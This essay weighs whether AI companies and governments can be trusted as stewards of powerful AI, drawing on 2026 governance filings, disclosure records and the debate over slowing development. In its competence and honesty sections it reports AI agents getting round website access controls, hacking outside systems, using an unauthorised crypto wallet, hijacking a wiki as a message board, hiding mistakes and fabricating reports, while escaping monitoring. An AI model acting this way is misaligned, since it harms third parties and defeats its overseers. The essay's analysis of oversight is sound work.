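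Even the power to choose directors matters little if the trustees don't use it. When loops wrote, in early October 2026, one of the Trust's four seats on the seven-member board had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, one of the shareholders' three, broke ties, so the Trust's directors would have lost if the two groups had disagreed.

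For years outsiders also couldn't tell who could overrule the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that shareholders could apparently modify or abolish it, on terms that Anthropic had not published. loops found no such power in the company's charter, which requires the Trust's consent to convert its share into an ordinary one. loops inferred that any way of dissolving the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret.

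The October filing set out a new division of votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains most of it:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
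| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Election and removal of most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The founders' share of this power lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in their company, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have left. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In October its four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

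If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's rules give formal power to its leaders and staff together, the same combination that defeated OpenAI's board. This is more transparent than OpenAI's arrangement in 2023, because investors and the public can see in advance who would win a dispute. But the Trust could then restrain the founders only when employees were unwilling to side with them. Anthropic completed its share sale in November and, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), expected to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds. Public investors can't outvote the founders, but employees who own shares will now see every day how much a delayed release costs them.

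The trustees' position also shows the limits of the fiduciary label. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says that they are insulated from financial interest in the company. This removes one motive for betraying the public but doesn't give them a motive to be diligent. The company and groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but the agreement seems to give no such right to the public the Trust is supposed to help.

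### What to look for in a steward

Someone who agrees with Hawley that reliability is enough should ignore what a steward says about its values and look at how often its safeguards fail, who tests them and how quickly the steward repairs them. She should also find out which individuals are responsible for each safeguard, because those are the people she can properly blame.

Bennett's account, like O'Neill's criterion of reliability, makes it important to examine occasions when keeping a commitment required a sacrifice. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, told ABC News that the real test of a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit is costly. An outsider would also want to know whether the steward acted as it did on those occasions because of the commitment, and whether the steward has ever changed course because someone outside gave it a good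 reason.

Hume's approach requires a list of everything the overseers depend on. A board that can dismiss a chief executive also needs its own source of information, staff who will keep working, and money that the chief executive's allies can't withdraw. Outsiders should also read the rules for changing the rules and check that vacant seats have been filled. Of the three approaches, this one is the most useful for judging a new steward, because outsiders can examine its structure before it has much of a record. However, a structure can be sound on paper and still fail, as OpenAI's did when its staff threatened to leave.

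## What the record of companies and governments shows

Outsiders can also judge a steward by what it has done. Companies and governments now have a record with powerful AI, most of it from 2025 and 2026. No international body has one, because none yet holds a frontier AI system (one of the most capable of its time). People who prefer an international steward are therefore comparing a proposal with institutions whose faults are already public, which gives the proposal an unfair advantage.

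### Competence

A company can't control an AI system if it doesn't know what the system is doing. During 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own with tools such as web browsers) took a series of unauthorised actions. By mid-October the company had described 19 cases on a public web page. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

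In one case from June, an agent tried to get hospital data from a government website, which blocked the request. The agent got round the access controls and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds. Its reasoning log contains several doubts about whether this was ethical. OpenAI used a second AI model to grade the agent's work, and this grader marked some of the agent's answers as correct. Such mistakes matter because training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever gets good marks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has suggested that graders rewarded cheating in earlier training runs, and that this may be why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the most recent case, from 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

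The total of 19 is hard to interpret, because a company that never looked would have found none, but the delays are better evidence. On 26 June an agent made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI did not find out until September. A company that takes more than two months to notice what its own agent did during a test may also be slow to notice a theft.

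Some of the agents were also running without the usual safeguards. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) describes a press briefing on 29 September at which Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI discussed how companies handle models before anyone outside sees them. Chan said that these models hadn't necessarily gone through much safety testing and that companies had not deployed internal safeguards. He thought this was potentially a factor in the recent incidents but didn't point to a specific one.

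OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' activity. Anthropic said its Claude models hacked three companies during tests while running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions.

Testers have a respectable reason to turn some safeguards off, because they have to stop a model from refusing if they want to know the worst it can do. But this doesn't explain turning off monitoring, since watching an agent needn't limit what it can do. Chan also concluded that the safety tests companies publish may not represent how they have actually used the models. Readers of a safety report could then learn a lot about the public version of a model but very little about the version the company was running internally months earlier.

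OpenAI has since responded in ways that count in its favour. It says it has blocked models from accessing the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all of that activity. In September it disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. One employee of the independent evaluator METR and one of Redwood Research then spent three weeks attacking its monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A company that lets outsiders look for such flaws is more likely to fix them. But blocking internet access is a simple precaution, and OpenAI took it only after its agents had broken into other people's computers.

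Governments have also been slow to notice problems. Early on 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website for health spending figures. No Australian agency detected it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI reported the breach by email on 10 September, and the agency responsible for Medicare didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Australia did not control the agent, but a government that held a dangerous system would need staff who noticed a break-in and knew whom to call.

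### Honesty

Outsiders would probably never have learned of most of the 19 cases if OpenAI had kept quiet, so its decision to publish them is evidence of honesty. OpenAI released the first six reports under its new disclosure framework on 16 September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). They included models that tried to conceal mistakes and fabricate data, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. OpenAI also made an admission that few companies volunteer about their main product. It said the industry had not solved alignment (getting AI to do what its developers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

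The timing makes this less impressive. Nine days earlier, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) had reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board, and that the company stayed quiet about it for weeks. OpenAI may have started publishing because it thought journalists would find the incidents anyway. The order of events doesn't prove this, and disclosure that begins under pressure can still be useful if it continues.

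The best-documented delay followed the Medicare breach. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent hacked into the Medicare site. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, following a review of billions of past runs. The company told Australia 29 days later.

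The two parts of the delay reflect different failings. For up to 54 days OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, which is a matter of competence. After finding out, it waited another 29 days. It may have needed some of that time to work out what the agent had reached, but it could have sent a short warning on the first day and the details later.

The way OpenAI notified Australia was also a problem. It emailed notice of a "security vulnerability" to an address where members of the public can report flaws. The email said that an OpenAI model had found the flaw and used it to read parts of internal files, that a review had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and that OpenAI would brief the agency. Nothing in it seems to be false, but an official skimming the inbox would have taken it for a tip from a member of the public rather than a notice from the company whose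 agent had broken in. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI took "way too long" and called the way it notified the government unacceptable. He dated the breach to 18 July, a month later than the documents do, so the delay was longer than he first told the public.

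The Australian government's conduct was mixed. The messages show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. Albanese made it public about two weeks after the email arrived. But the government released the messages when a senator asked for them, even though they showed how slowly its officials had passed on the news.

The United States has been much less open about a far graver event. On 28 February 2026 a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and reportedly killed around 120 children. The American campaign used AI prominently to select targets, and press reports have linked Anthropic's model to the strike. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part. It also delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report relayed in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed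 intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The administration was still silent after four months, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the results on 13 July.

If O'Neill is right that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, the Pentagon could say it has only been secretive. It has not hidden that it is investigating, and armed forces have some good reasons not to explain how they choose targets. But its silence prevents outsiders from judging its competence as well as its honesty. They can't tell whether AI contributed to the mistake, or whether a person who might have caught it had time to look.

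Even the supplier's chief executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system when he was asked about the company's possible role. He also maintained that the use had not crossed the company's red lines, because a human made the final decision. It is hard to see how he could be confident of the second statement given the first. A human also makes the final decision when someone approves a target after glancing at a screen for a few seconds, and Amodei couldn't rule that out without knowing how the system was used.

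These cases don't show that companies are more honest than governments, because OpenAI only had to admit to a break-in that exposed some health statistics, while the Pentagon would have to explain the deaths of children in a war. But the American government has also been secretive about less painful matters. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* describes a voluntary White House process for testing whether advanced models are dangerous in cyberattacks. The White House has refused to disclose much about the process, so AI companies, Congress and American allies struggle to assess how rigorous it is.

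### Reliability

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models, protecting model weights and reporting risks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored every company on each. Two researchers separately judged all 480 combinations and agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

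The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst, with four. The companies did particularly badly on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored nothing. (The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The individual scores it reports fit the lower figure.)

A score of zero means that the researchers found no published evidence that a company had kept its commitment. The company may still have kept it, because most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and security staff have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail. So the study is a better guide to whether companies provide usable evidence than to whether they are reliable.

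Some of the high scores are generous. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that made no such models passed automatically. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even where a company's other conduct undermined the same goal. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

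The individual indicators suggest that companies most readily document what already suits them. All 16 had published what their models could do, which also helps sell them. Only Anthropic had reported having a programme for detecting threats from its own staff, and none got credit for supporting efforts to help citizens understand the technology. In Hardin's terms, much of this record is compatible with companies having interests that merely coincide with the public's.

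A broader and more recent scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew about, and the institute averaged them. No company got an overall grade above C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Four companies appear in both studies:

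| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) | Preparation for extreme risks (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | D+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | D+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | F |

The two studies rank these companies in nearly the same order, but this could be because both depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a company could improve its grade by lying convincingly. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are also odd measures of conduct: whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a matter of opinion.

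The index also shows how quickly a grade can go out of date. It praised OpenAI's risk assessment for the breadth of its tests and its use of outside testers. Sixteen days after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare site.

The index is more informative about promises that could put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four have weakened or dropped those pledges, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A company can defend this change, because the public may be no safer if it stops alone and a less careful competitor overtakes it. Admitting this openly is also better than quietly ignoring the old promise. But the competitors existed when the companies made the pledges.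 Anyone who relied on a company to stop, whatever its competitors did, has learned that the company would not keep that commitment once doing so seemed likely to put it at a disadvantage.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also committed to giving independent evaluators the same access as employees and letting them publish their findings with only limited redactions. METR has already published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that AI companies have often paid the same reviewers for other work and hired away their staff. A better test of the commitment will come when an evaluator wants to publish a finding that would delay a release.

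Governments can also be unreliable. The White House obtained the eight commitments but set up no way to monitor whether companies kept them. The Biden administration's executive order on AI was binding but did not last beyond the change of president, while the voluntary commitments remained in place, at least formally.

### Motive

Anthropic has long warned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and in September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow the development of its most powerful models. In November the company completed a very large sale of shares to the public, which can make these warnings seem insincere.

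A company that warns about the dangers of AI while raising enormous sums to build it may be sincere. If its leaders believe that someone will build very powerful AI whatever they do, and that they would be more careful than others, they need the money to stay at the frontier. But an insincere company also has reasons to issue warnings. Warnings can make its product seem powerful to investors, and they may lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. American law also requires a company that sells shares to disclose material risks, so warnings in its share documents are weak evidence of candour.

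Conduct is evidence of a motive only if people with a different motive would be less likely to act the same way. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is sincere, meaning it would give up a great deal of money to prevent a catastrophe. If 90% of sincere companies would issue public warnings and 60% of insincere ones would too, the warnings raise her estimate to 60%. If the company then sells shares, which both kinds are equally likely to do, her estimate stays at 60%. If it also gives up a valuable contract on principle, which half of sincere companies would do but only a tenth of insincere ones, her estimate rises to 88%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a sacrifice can count for more than years of warnings.

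Anthropic made one such sacrifice when it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. This is probably the best evidence of good motives in any AI company's recent record. It isn't conclusive, because a refusal can also attract customers and staff who admire it. If 30% of insincere companies would have refused for the sake of their reputation, the outsider's estimate would be only 71%. Anthropic's weaker pledge to pause should lower that estimate again. The share sale is better evidence of the pressures the company will face than of its motives so far.

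OpenAI's calls for regulation raise the same difficulty. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the heads of AI companies who asked the United Nations to regulate the technology in September, the same week that Albanese rebuked him over Medicare. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that OpenAI was also backing a bill in Congress that would require companies to embed outside evaluators in their development work. Support for a binding law is better evidence of a company's motives than a speech. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators can't change companies' behaviour without further measures, such as a duty to fix the faults that evaluators find. A company gives up little by supporting evaluators who can't stop a release, so OpenAI's motives would be clearer if it kept supporting the bill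 after Congress gave evaluators that power.

Governments have mixed motives as well. The White House has played down the risks of AI and argued that slowing down would help China. A government that wants to win an AI race has good reason to protect its country's models from foreign spies, which also serves the public, but much less reason to publicise its own testers' finding that its country's leading model is unsafe.

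### What people tell pollsters about AI

Surveys often ask people what they think of AI rather than whom they trust to hold dangerous systems. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) analyses provisional World Values Survey answers from 40,960 people in 24 country samples, who said whether they thought AI was good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology best predicted a favourable answer. When Flanders and Nungsari sorted people into eleven groups by their other values and social position, the share with a favourable view ranged only from 49% to 62%.

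People can favour AI without trusting whoever runs it, though a politician could easily present a favourable majority as public confidence. Flanders and Nungsari describe how one person may welcome AI because she trusts her country's institutions to manage it, and another because he thinks those institutions are corrupt and hopes machines will replace them. The survey can't separate these two reasons. Even a poll that asked people whether they would rather see a company or a government in charge would have the defect O'Neill finds in polls about doctors, since someone who preferred governments in general might still not want the Pentagon to have the system.

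### Good conduct when little is at stake

Suppose a company had kept all of its last 50 public commitments. If its future commitments were like those 50, an outsider could be 95% confident that it would break fewer than about 6% of them. But most commitments that companies have kept, such as publishing a description of a model, required little sacrifice, so they give almost no information about whether a company would give up a decisive lead or report a failure that could shut the company down.

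A company may behave well in order to reach a position where it can gain from behaving badly. If it meant to misuse a very powerful system, it would first need investors to fund it and regulators to leave it alone, so it would have reason to keep even small promises. Until it had the system, it would look much like a company that meant well.

Bad conduct at low stakes is somewhat more informative, because an institution that hides small failures usually has more reason to hide large ones. But this inference can also be wrong, because people take more care over serious matters. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the information that OpenAI's agent reached as "not particularly sensitive", and it has since become public. OpenAI took 29 days to report the breach after recording it. If the agent had taken patients' records, the company might have told the Australian government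 the same day, or it might have waited longer because it had more to lose.

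## When distrust is the reasonable default

Outsiders who can't tell from a steward's record whether it will behave well still have to decide how to treat it. A long liberal tradition advises them to distrust anyone with great power, on the grounds that they risk a great deal by trusting and lose little by refusing to. In September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies asked for limits on their own industry, and many people refused to trust them. What happened next gives some idea of how much people can lose by refusing.

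### Between trust and distrust

Someone who doesn't trust a company may have no view of it, such as a farmer who has never heard of the company whose AI endangers her.

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit examines a more watchful state in *Distrust*, the collection that Hardin edited. People typically put off judging someone until they have specific grounds for trust or distrust, but stay mildly wary of his intentions in the meantime. A regulator is wary in this way if she reads a company's safety report looking for signs that it might be false, without having concluded that it is.

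Distrust, in Hawley's sense, means doubting that a party will meet a commitment. It is a criticism, so it can be unfair, and it needs much more evidence than wariness, which is not an accusation. If the regulator found that the company had deleted an alarming test result, she would have grounds to move from wariness to distrust.

People can take precautions without distrusting anyone. A shop owner counts the cash in the till every evening, whether or not she trusts the cashier. Countries may act as though they distrust each other more than they do, because misplaced trust between them can do grievous harm. Distrusting stewards of dangerous AI by default need only mean that outsiders take the precautions that suit an untrustworthy steward before they know whether they are dealing with one.

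### Hume's knaves and Madison's rivals

Hume gave the best-known statement of this policy in his essay "Of the Independency of Parliament" (1741). He wrote that anyone who designs a constitution should suppose every man to be "a knave" who pursues only his private interest. He didn't believe that most people were knaves, and he admitted that it was strange for a maxim to be true in politics but "false in fact". Part of his explanation was that people behave worse in groups, where concern for their reputation restrains them less. A member of a party can count on his own side to approve of whatever helps it. The same may be true of the staff of an AI company, who spend their days among people who believe in its mission.

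In his article "Liberal Distrust" (2002), Hardin reads Hume's maxim as risk aversion and not as misanthropy. A householder who locks her door doesn't think her neighbours are thieves. The argument that Hardin finds in Hume and in James Madison, one of the framers of the US constitution, runs roughly as follows:

1. Some of the people who gain power will abuse it.
2. Citizens can't reliably tell in advance which ones.
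3. Citizens who trust a government that doesn't deserve it may suffer a disaster.
4. Citizens who distrust a government that does deserve trust lose far less.
5. Citizens should therefore want a government that would be tolerable even in the hands of people who don't deserve trust.

Distrust can be reasonable even when most leaders are honest, because institutions outlast the people who run them. Citizens who give a power to a president they admire also give it to successors they know nothing about. If each president has an independent 90% chance of being honest, the chance that ten in a row are honest is about 35%.

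Madison applied the argument in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788). "If men were angels, no government would be necessary," he wrote, and angels don't govern men either. The constitution he defended divides power between Congress, the president and the courts, and between the federal government and the states, so that each office-holder's ambition gets in the way of the others'. None of them has to be good, so long as each dislikes losing power to the rest. (Jeremy Bentham later proposed many other devices with the same purpose.)

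The argument for distrust is weakest in its claim that misplaced distrust does far less harm than misplaced trust. That claim was easier to accept in Madison's time, when people expected little from a national government and could put up with one that acted slowly. But people who need an institution to act can lose a great deal by distrusting it, like the parents in O'Neill's example who refused the measles vaccine.

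The losses from mistaken distrust are also harder to see than those from mistaken trust. An investor who trusts a swindler finds out when her money disappears, but one who turns away an honest partner may never learn what she missed. People who judge from experience will therefore tend to underestimate the losses from distrust.

### Distrust in Birmingham

The philosopher Meena Krishnamurthy thinks distrust can do more than protect people from loss. In "(White) Tyranny and the Democratic Value of Distrust" (2015), she draws on Martin Luther King's account of the 1963 campaign against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama. She defines distrust as a confident belief that a person, group or institution will not act justly.

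Black residents of Birmingham had good grounds for distrust. The city's merchants had promised to take down the humiliating racial signs in their shops, but they removed only a few and soon put those back up. White moderates advised patience. King concluded that the moderates would not act justly of their own accord, so he and others marched and boycotted instead of waiting. Krishnamurthy argues that this kind of distrust is valuable to a democracy because it moves people to resist tyranny, including tyranny by a majority that considers itself good.

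Her definition is stricter than Hume's maxim. A designer can suppose that officials are knaves without any evidence about them, but a confident belief that they will act unjustly needs evidence, which the broken promise supplied. The protesters also used their distrust well. The movement pressed for laws that would bind merchants whether or not they changed their minds, and won one in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. If the protesters had refused to support any law backed by politicians whose motives they doubted, their distrust would have been just as reasonable but would have helped the merchants.

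### The price of refusing trust

A short calculation shows how much depends on the cost of distrust. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. People have to decide whether to trust a party that is trustworthy with probability p. Well-placed trust gains them G and misplaced trust loses them L. If they refuse, they stay where they are. On average, trusting is worth pG − (1 − p)L, so it pays when

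p > L/(G + L).

If the potential gain from trusting a party equals the potential loss, the probability that the party is trustworthy has to exceed 0.5 for trust to be reasonable. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the probability has to exceed 0.99, so people should refuse to trust a party even if they are 98% sure that it is trustworthy. These numbers illustrate Hardin's argument, which doesn't require a low opinion of anyone.

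Now let refusing trust cost C. Trust pays when pG − (1 − p)L is greater than −C, or equivalently when

p > (L − C)/(G + L).

| Gain from well-placed trust (G) | Loss from misplaced trust (L) | Cost of refusing (C) | Trust pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 99 | 5 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 99 | 50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 9,999 | 50 | 0.995 |

When C is 50 and L is 99, people do better to trust a party even if it is slightly more likely than not to betray them. The possible loss is the same as before, but refusing now sets them back so much that caution is no longer worthwhile. The last row shows that the size of C matters relative to L, since the same C of 50 counts for little beside a loss of 9,999.

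With dangerous AI, refusing trust could itself lead to a catastrophe, for example by delaying a safeguard that would have prevented it. Let r be the probability that refusing causes a loss as large as L, so C = rL. If G is small compared with L, the condition is roughly 1 − p < r. People should then trust the party if its betrayal is less likely than an equal disaster caused by their refusal. A C of 50 in the table means r is about one half, which is extreme. An r of 5% lowers the threshold only from 0.99 to 0.94, and few institutions could meet either standard.

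The calculation also assumes that people must either trust a company or refuse to. Legislators can usually rely on a company and have it supervised, and in September 2026 some of the companies were asking for supervision.

### A proposal to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that a group of OpenAI's agents had gone after targets unrelated to their task in the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He thought that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

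His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development, with help from their governments where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay or its general direction within nine hours. Musk had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Olson (2026) wrote in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that four companies had "endorsed a potential pause", and stock markets dipped on the Monday.

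The companies had offered to slow progress, so "pause" was the wrong word. Amodei wrote in his essay that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, and Altman also said that progress would stay rapid, just slower than it could be. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Some of the argument that September was therefore about a plan none of the four had proposed.

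### What the critics objected to

The most common objection was that the plan would protect the companies that wrote it. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the push for oversight an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Olson reports that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley repeatedly pointed out that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Businesses that use cheap Chinese models also worried that an effort to control AI could lead to restrictions on those models.

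Sacks also objected to the terms. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies they were free to stop building superintelligence whenever they liked. He opposed an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would replace product liability. He thought customers and investors already gave the companies reason to be careful.

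In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that each of his proposals benefits Anthropic and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. Banks accept supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects the AI industry to capture its evaluators unless the government has similar power over it. He would prefer a more aggressive Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also supports regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

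These critics distrusted Amodei in different senses. Karpf expects Anthropic to drop its commitments when they become inconvenient, which is distrust as Hawley defines it. The investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, thought Amodei was surely sincere, though he added that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business in the long run. He objected, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence". That objection is closer to Hume's maxim, since it would apply however honest those few humans were.

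### The companies' replies

Amodei anticipated the charge of regulatory capture in his essay. His main answer was to commit Anthropic to outside evaluators immediately, whatever its competitors did, and OpenAI made the same commitment. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would work with other leading developers with or without government support. Altman said safety measures had significant costs but pacing would be worth them. The industry was not united, since Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

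Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is hard to reconcile with what Amodei had proposed in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory outside testing of large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block any model that failed. Amodei also wanted protections against political favouritism, because an official who can block a release can use that power to punish a company that has annoyed the president. A liberal in Hardin's sense would agree, since distrusting companies is no reason to trust the state.

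The companies' case was weaker on antitrust. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. But laws against cartels exist because competitors who agree to produce less often do so at their customers' expense, and an agreement to develop AI more slowly is an agreement to produce less of something. Sacks's point is good even if every company involved is sincere, but it is a much stronger objection to companies setting the limit among themselves than to a limit set by law.

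Product liability, his preferred alternative, makes a company pay for harm after it has happened. This works well for a faulty car, but the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the possible damage, as in an epidemic, exceeds what the company is worth. The European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December, which should make companies more careful about ordinary defects.

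Sacks also proposed a test of sincerity. If the companies did not slow down on their own, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick. Slowing down would have been good evidence of a company's motives, but even a sincere company might have kept going for fear that a careless competitor would get ahead. Sacks had also spent that day promoting the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up, which implies that a company that passed his test would have harmed the country.

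### Motives and merits

In AP's *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, a reporter asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings. The question was fair, but the answer couldn't settle whether Congress should adopt the plan. A company that makes seat belts will profit from a law that requires them in every car, and that is no reason to reject the law. The law's merit depends on whether seat belts save lives at a reasonable cost, which legislators can learn from sources other than the company.

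A proposer's motives matter when others have to take its word. Amodei's warning about the next 6 to 12 months is an example, because he runs a company with unreleased models and knows things about them that outsiders don't. People who doubt his honesty should give his forecast less weight until someone independent has seen the evidence.

Motives also matter when a plan leaves choices to its author. If Anthropic can select its evaluators and end their access, the public depends on how it uses those powers. If a statute set the same rule and a regulator selected the evaluators, the outcome would depend much less on Anthropic's character. Motives are also relevant to disputes over whether METR, which Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is independent enough.

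A plan's omissions are a less obvious danger. A self-interested author may propose only sensible measures but leave out equally sensible ones that would hurt its own interests. Karpf's mention of the Federal Trade Commission is useful for this reason, whatever one thinks of his view of Amodei. The remedy is to add the missing measures.

Several objections to a bill Anthropic drafted that autumn did not depend on any theory about the company's motives. The bill leaked in October. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company had written it for a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas in legislative form. Cimino said some ideas, such as those on pacing, were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law.

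Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Sacks objected that it treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model, a threshold he said would eventually catch start-ups (*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 24/7 Wall St., 2026). Both objections would be just as strong if a charity had written the bill, and legislators could meet them by amending it, for example by raising the threshold or keeping the state laws. Amendments could not answer the complaint that Anthropic should not have written the bill.

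### What the delay may cost

Olson concluded that a lack of trust in the companies made swift oversight unlikely. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed something much lighter than a law, a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence that President Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, and refers only vaguely to future laws. Trump praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei signed but called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

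This was an odd result for a debate in which so many people had said that AI companies couldn't be trusted. A new constitution could withhold power from the people Madison distrusted, but the AI companies already had theirs in September. Refusing their request for rules left that power in place, and the public still depended on the companies' restraint, with little assurance beyond their signatures. The same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

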